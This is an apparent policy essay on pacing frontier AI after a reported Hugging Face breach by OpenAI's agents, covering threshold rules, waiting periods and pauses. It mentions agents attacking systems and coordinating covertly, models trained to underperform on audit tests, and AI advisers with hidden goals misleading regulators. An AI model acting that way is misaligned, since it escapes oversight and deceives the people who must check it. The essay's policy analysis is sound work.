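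The signatories of a frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution. The call sets no deadlines and binds neither the companies nor the signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, had not signed, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India.

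The appeal came together quickly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Governments would take far longer to agree to admit inspectors.

Many people in the industry wanted governments to go further. In late July, staff from several rival AI companies asked Washington to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). On 23 September, the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, welcomed the leaders' calls in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, but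 said the situation was urgent and needed practical solutions.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the nuclear hotline of 1963, the channel lets rivals talk in a crisis without limiting what they build. It helps only if each government learns about incidents at its own companies and chooses to report them.

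Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained that commitment. Officials on each side could therefore remember it differently, and neither side could check whether the other was complying.

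### The cryptography warning

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, before anyone was known to have exploited them. Each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, then went public on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not name the algorithms or explain how to attack them. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both moved up their own switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027.

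The US National Security Agency had already acted on 2 December, when it urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

This response began before any known attack, partly because experts had already done the hardest work by developing replacement algorithms for a different danger, quantum computers. Nobody had to invent or negotiate a remedy. The companies, their customers and the government also all wanted secure communications. Adopting new algorithms does not require an AI company to slow its research, whereas stricter isolation for AI agents takes time away from research, as OpenAI found.

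The case is weaker evidence about total response speed than it seems. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate how long recognition took. Independent experts can't check the diagnosis while the methods are secret. The weaknesses will remain until organisations replace the old algorithms, and two companies' deadlines don't guarantee that others will do so. The announcement also caused Bitcoin's price to fall sharply, even though the findings reportedly did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance (Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, 2026).

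### Learning in months, or mostly talk?

The table dates the response to the Hugging Face breach from 11 July, when it began, to 6 December.

| Stage | OpenAI | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 9 days | 20 days at most (European Commission) |
| Diagnosis | 46 days, ending in a published report | Unfinished after 148 days |
| Decision | First new controls after 9 days | No new binding rules; formal EU investigations in preparation |
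| Enforcement | OpenAI's own monitoring, still expanding in late August | A duty to answer the EU's questions, under the existing AI Act |

An optimist can point out that this is much faster than the two-year cycle in earlier examples, which allowed six months for recognition and diagnosis together. OpenAI published a detailed diagnosis in a quarter of that time. The Commission started using its new powers within weeks of getting them, and world leaders took up the issue within three months. Inquiries are also necessary for learning. If the Commission had imposed rules in August, it might have fixed the wrong problem, as OpenAI did in early July.

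Jackson and Ford are much more pessimistic. They think the government, Congress, safety researchers and the AI companies are all completely unprepared, and they find the limits of the outside investigation even more alarming than its findings. The international response partly supports their view. Governments adopted the notification convention within five months of Chernobyl, while the Hugging Face breach had led only to a joint appeal and a channel between two countries after the same length of time. But Chernobyl was a far worse disaster, and the AI incidents may have done too little harm to create the same pressure.

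The optimistic reading fits the companies better than the governments. OpenAI and Anthropic could change their own tests within days because they needed nobody's permission. For the same reason, they could reverse those changes, and their competitors don't have to copy them. Among governments, only the European Commission had imposed a duty in response, which was to supply information. It could do so because the EU had passed a law before the incidents.

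The first reports of formal EU investigations came five months after the breach, which is not slow for a public inquiry but is more than half of a nine-month window. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they grew about 2.4-fold in those five months. By September 2027, when a quick amendment to the AI Act might pass, they would have grown about 11-fold since the breach.

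## Can preparation make up for a short learning period?

A government that starts work only after an AI incident spends much of a short window drafting rules and hiring inspectors, a good part of which it could do beforehand. Some preparation proposals would shorten the learning cycle, while others would lengthen the window or reduce how much anyone has to learn from a crisis.

### Shortening the learning cycle

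The broadest set of proposals comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan and colleagues published in September 2026. The authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They think an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

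Reporting duties would help institutions recognize a takeoff sooner. Companies use their newest AI systems internally first, and existing laws either do not properly cover that use or do not specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help economists estimate *r*, the returns to research effort. Anthropic already voluntarily publishes the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Officials who saw comparable figures from every company each month would notice such a change long before it showed up in products.

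Incident reports are harder to use. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases caused no known harm. An agency that received all of them could easily overlook a serious one.

Inspectors inside the companies could help identify it. Chan and colleagues compare them to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and also suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally. A law could give inspectors a right to stay, which the evaluators now at Anthropic and OpenAI lack. But inspectors would also need staff and authority. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework under which the US government's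 AI testing centre would evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a model, and a company could release it if the centre missed its deadline.

Emergency plans can settle in advance who has to act and what they may do. Chan and colleagues want governments to agree procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research workloads, and to plan for a loss of control, a labour market shock and a geopolitical crisis. Officials can also rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior government officials, responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. An exercise like this can reveal, before a real emergency, that two agencies each expect the other to take charge.

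### A threshold rule, from measurement to action

Legislators can also decide in advance, by writing a rule that takes effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes the components of such a rule. Auditors would measure the abilities of each company's best internal model, and the results would determine how much computing power the company could use to make AI more capable.

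Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability index used to rise by one point a month and that the law limits the rise to 1.5 points a month, averaged over three months. In normal times, an AI company must use at least 50% of its computing power to serve customers and 5% for safety research, so it can use up to 45% to improve its models.

1. On 1 March, auditors give the company's best internal model a score of 160. On 1 June, they give its successor 166, so the index has risen by two points a month.
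2. The auditors spend two weeks repeating the tests and hearing the company's objections. On 15 June they confirm that the company has exceeded the limit.
3. The required shares rise automatically to 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, the levels that the AI Futures Project suggests. The company has until 15 July to comply.
4. From then on, auditors check the records of what the chips are doing. The company can spend at most 5% of its computing power on improving its models until a later measurement shows that the pace has fallen.

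This response takes four and a half months from the first measurement, compared with two years for the learning cycle in earlier examples. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.2-fold during the response, compared with 64-fold over two years.

The company's computing power for improving models falls ninefold. If AI did all the research labour, labour and experiments would both shrink ninefold, and so would the pace of algorithmic progress in the formula Cotra uses. The real effect would be weaker, because safety research also produces ideas that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that these ideas would be equivalent to another 5% of computing power, making the cut about 4.5-fold. The AI Futures Project would also require companies to publish their safety research. A company that disguised other work as safety research would then be giving that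 work to its competitors, so auditors would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety.

A rule that legislators write before they have the evidence may measure the wrong thing. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell on both sides of 1.5, so the same company could be under or over the limit in this example. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes one supporter of a speed limit who admitted to having "no idea" how to measure it. Legislators would also have to fix the method in advance, which would make it easier for companies to game, for instance by training their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research records.

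The rule could also miss the danger altogether. An index of benchmark scores would not have revealed that OpenAI's agents were coordinating through a message board. But a rule that slows research is more robust than one that prescribes a technical fix, because it gives investigators time to diagnose a problem that nobody foresaw. Legislators can limit the damage from a badly chosen number by letting an agency revise it. They can also let American states go further than federal law, so that a state could correct a weak federal rule without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants states to have this freedom in most areas, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

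Automatic powers also carry a political risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a poorly written mechanism to slow every company except one it favours. For the AI Futures Project, an advantage of fixed computing shares is that they apply to every leading company equally and leave officials little discretion.

### Buying time

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development, alongside the abilities to make AI safer and to judge how dangerous it is. Restraint gives institutions more time to learn, but they benefit only if somebody uses that time to work on the other two.

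In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. He came to favour slowing down after progress accelerated in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

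Amodei's September plan has three steps. Every leading company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and a waiting period to slow progress. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

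A waiting period slows the software loop directly, because each model has to sit out before it can help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed a large training run by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain and assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement from early in the takeoff:

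| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, since Anthropic's other research continues.

A delay of 3.5 to 5 months is at most about a fifth of a two-year learning cycle, but it would help a government far more if it had a threshold rule ready. Adding four and a half months to the nine-month window from the first section would take an unprepared government from 0.375 of a cycle to 0.56, so it still wouldn't complete one. A government whose rule takes four and a half months to work would go from two cycles to three. This is the best argument for pursuing both kinds of preparation together, though the shorter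 cycle applies only to dangers the rule already covers.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed a stricter limit, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This limit would have the most effect when progress is fastest. It would probably also mean that the public and the government could use a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

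People who support "pacing" want very different things. Dean Ball, who signed a letter calling for it, told Mowshowitz's readers that he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of the explosion from its most dangerous stage. At 14 days for each generation, the total is 12 weeks.

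Lifland and his colleagues believe making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States could not slow down alone for that long without losing its lead over China, so their *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on an international agreement to control when AI reaches given levels of ability. In their preferred sequence, the United States pauses AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then tries very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race anyway, American companies resume as slowly as they can without falling behind.

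Paul Christiano would start with security. The halt to algorithmic work he called for in his interview with Patel would last until companies can protect both their research secrets and their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, someone might steal a dangerous system that a company had built but delayed using. He fears that once China had a copy, American companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Security therefore helps preserve the time institutions have to learn. It also conflicts with some of the other proposals, because outside inspectors and published safety research create more ways for secrets to leak. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals how their models are built, but every exception makes compliance with the rest of the rule harder to check.

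### What if rivals don't slow down?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. The more than 1,200 AI company employees who asked Washington for help with pacing in July acknowledged this problem, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes an economic model in which two companies compete to develop a technology. The further they develop it, the more likely they are to cause a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If they can monitor each other precisely enough, both eventually stop developing it. But each would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Inspectors could provide that confirmation, so they are useful for slowing AI down as well as for investigating incidents.

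In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that one leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if the others do not follow. A company can define such a pause to fit its own teams, so it needs no prior agreement. Irving was responding to Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving doubts that it is easier to persuade companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

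Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to limit what they produce by agreement. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation on safety. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Yet in a statement published by the New York State Assembly, state legislators urged the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, which is the kind of private agreement most open to legal challenge. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid most of this problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

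It would also answer an objection that Karpf (2026) raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning. A leader can gain from a rule that holds everyone in their current positions, even if he is sincere about the danger.

### Needing fewer crises

Institutions could also prepare for several futures at once, so that they rely less on crises to learn which one they are in. RAND, an American research organisation, recommends this in its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*. The right policy depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how close the danger is, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, and whether one of them could gain a decisive lead. RAND therefore wants the United States to fund measures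 now that would be useful under many different answers. These include ways to monitor computing power at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, regulators who understand AI, and emergency plans.

These investments would keep policies available ranging from developing superintelligence jointly with China to a worldwide moratorium. But some options expire while a government waits. If companies keep developing AI at full speed, the United States preserves its chance of dominance but uses up the time in which a moratorium could still work. Clark thinks actual American policy mostly resembles acceleration, like improving a car's engine and spending nothing on brakes.

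In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country more resilient without trying to limit the pace of AI. This avoids the problem of rivals who refuse to slow down. Resilience works better against some dangers than others. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Defences like vaccines have to exist before the attack.

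AI systems could take over some of the slow work of government, such as searching a company's records after an incident, comparing a draft rule with existing law, or summarising thousands of public comments. Chan and colleagues want officials to learn to use AI safely in policymaking and citizens to have timely access to systems that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

Advice from AI systems may be least trustworthy when officials most need it. Suppose a regulator asks an AI system whether a company should be allowed to train its successor. If the system has goals of its own, it has a reason to mislead the regulator, and nobody yet has a reliable method for using AI to oversee AI. Officials can reduce the risk by consulting older models and models from competing companies, and by giving AI systems work that people can check. But advice on whether to stop a training run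 that might be dangerous is hard to check in time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that better AI advice will help with many hard decisions, but argue that people cannot always leave such decisions to future AI systems. A decision can wait if good advice will arrive before the deadline and nobody can close off the options in the meantime. Among the challenges they discuss, governments can put off deciding how to divide the resources of outer space, as long as they stop anyone from seizing them first. But preventing an AI-enabled dictatorship cannot wait for AI advice, because a dictator who had already taken power would choose the advisers.

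### Pause now or later?

Most people in this debate would accept a pause at some point, but they disagree about whether a month of delay would be more useful now or closer to when AI becomes dangerous.

A month-long slowdown could achieve more if it came later, because researchers could study the dangerous systems, or similar ones, with help from more capable AI. The AI Futures Project said in August that it cared most about slowing down late in an intelligence explosion, when haste is riskiest. Slowing down later also means that any delay to AI's benefits comes later. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterward, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

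But pausing later may not be possible. Christiano fears theft, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little. She sees little risk that people would never start again, since they would be unlikely to forget a technology this useful.

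Suppose a month of delay late in the takeoff is worth three months now, but the chance that anyone will still be able to impose it is only one in four. The later month is then worth 0.75 of a month today, and pausing now is better. If the chance is one in two, the later month is worth 1.5 months and waiting is better. The dispute over when to pause therefore depends heavily on whether governments and companies will be able to stop when they want to, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a slowdown with little preparation. But no government put a binding limit on AI development in the five months after the Hugging Face breach.

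An early slowdown would give governments time to improve those odds. They could secure model weights, test verification methods and pass a law that lets them act quickly. This may explain why the AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible even though it values late delay more highly. Lifland sees a similar, smaller benefit in Anthropic's 14-day wait, which lets the company practise holding a model back before much depends on it.
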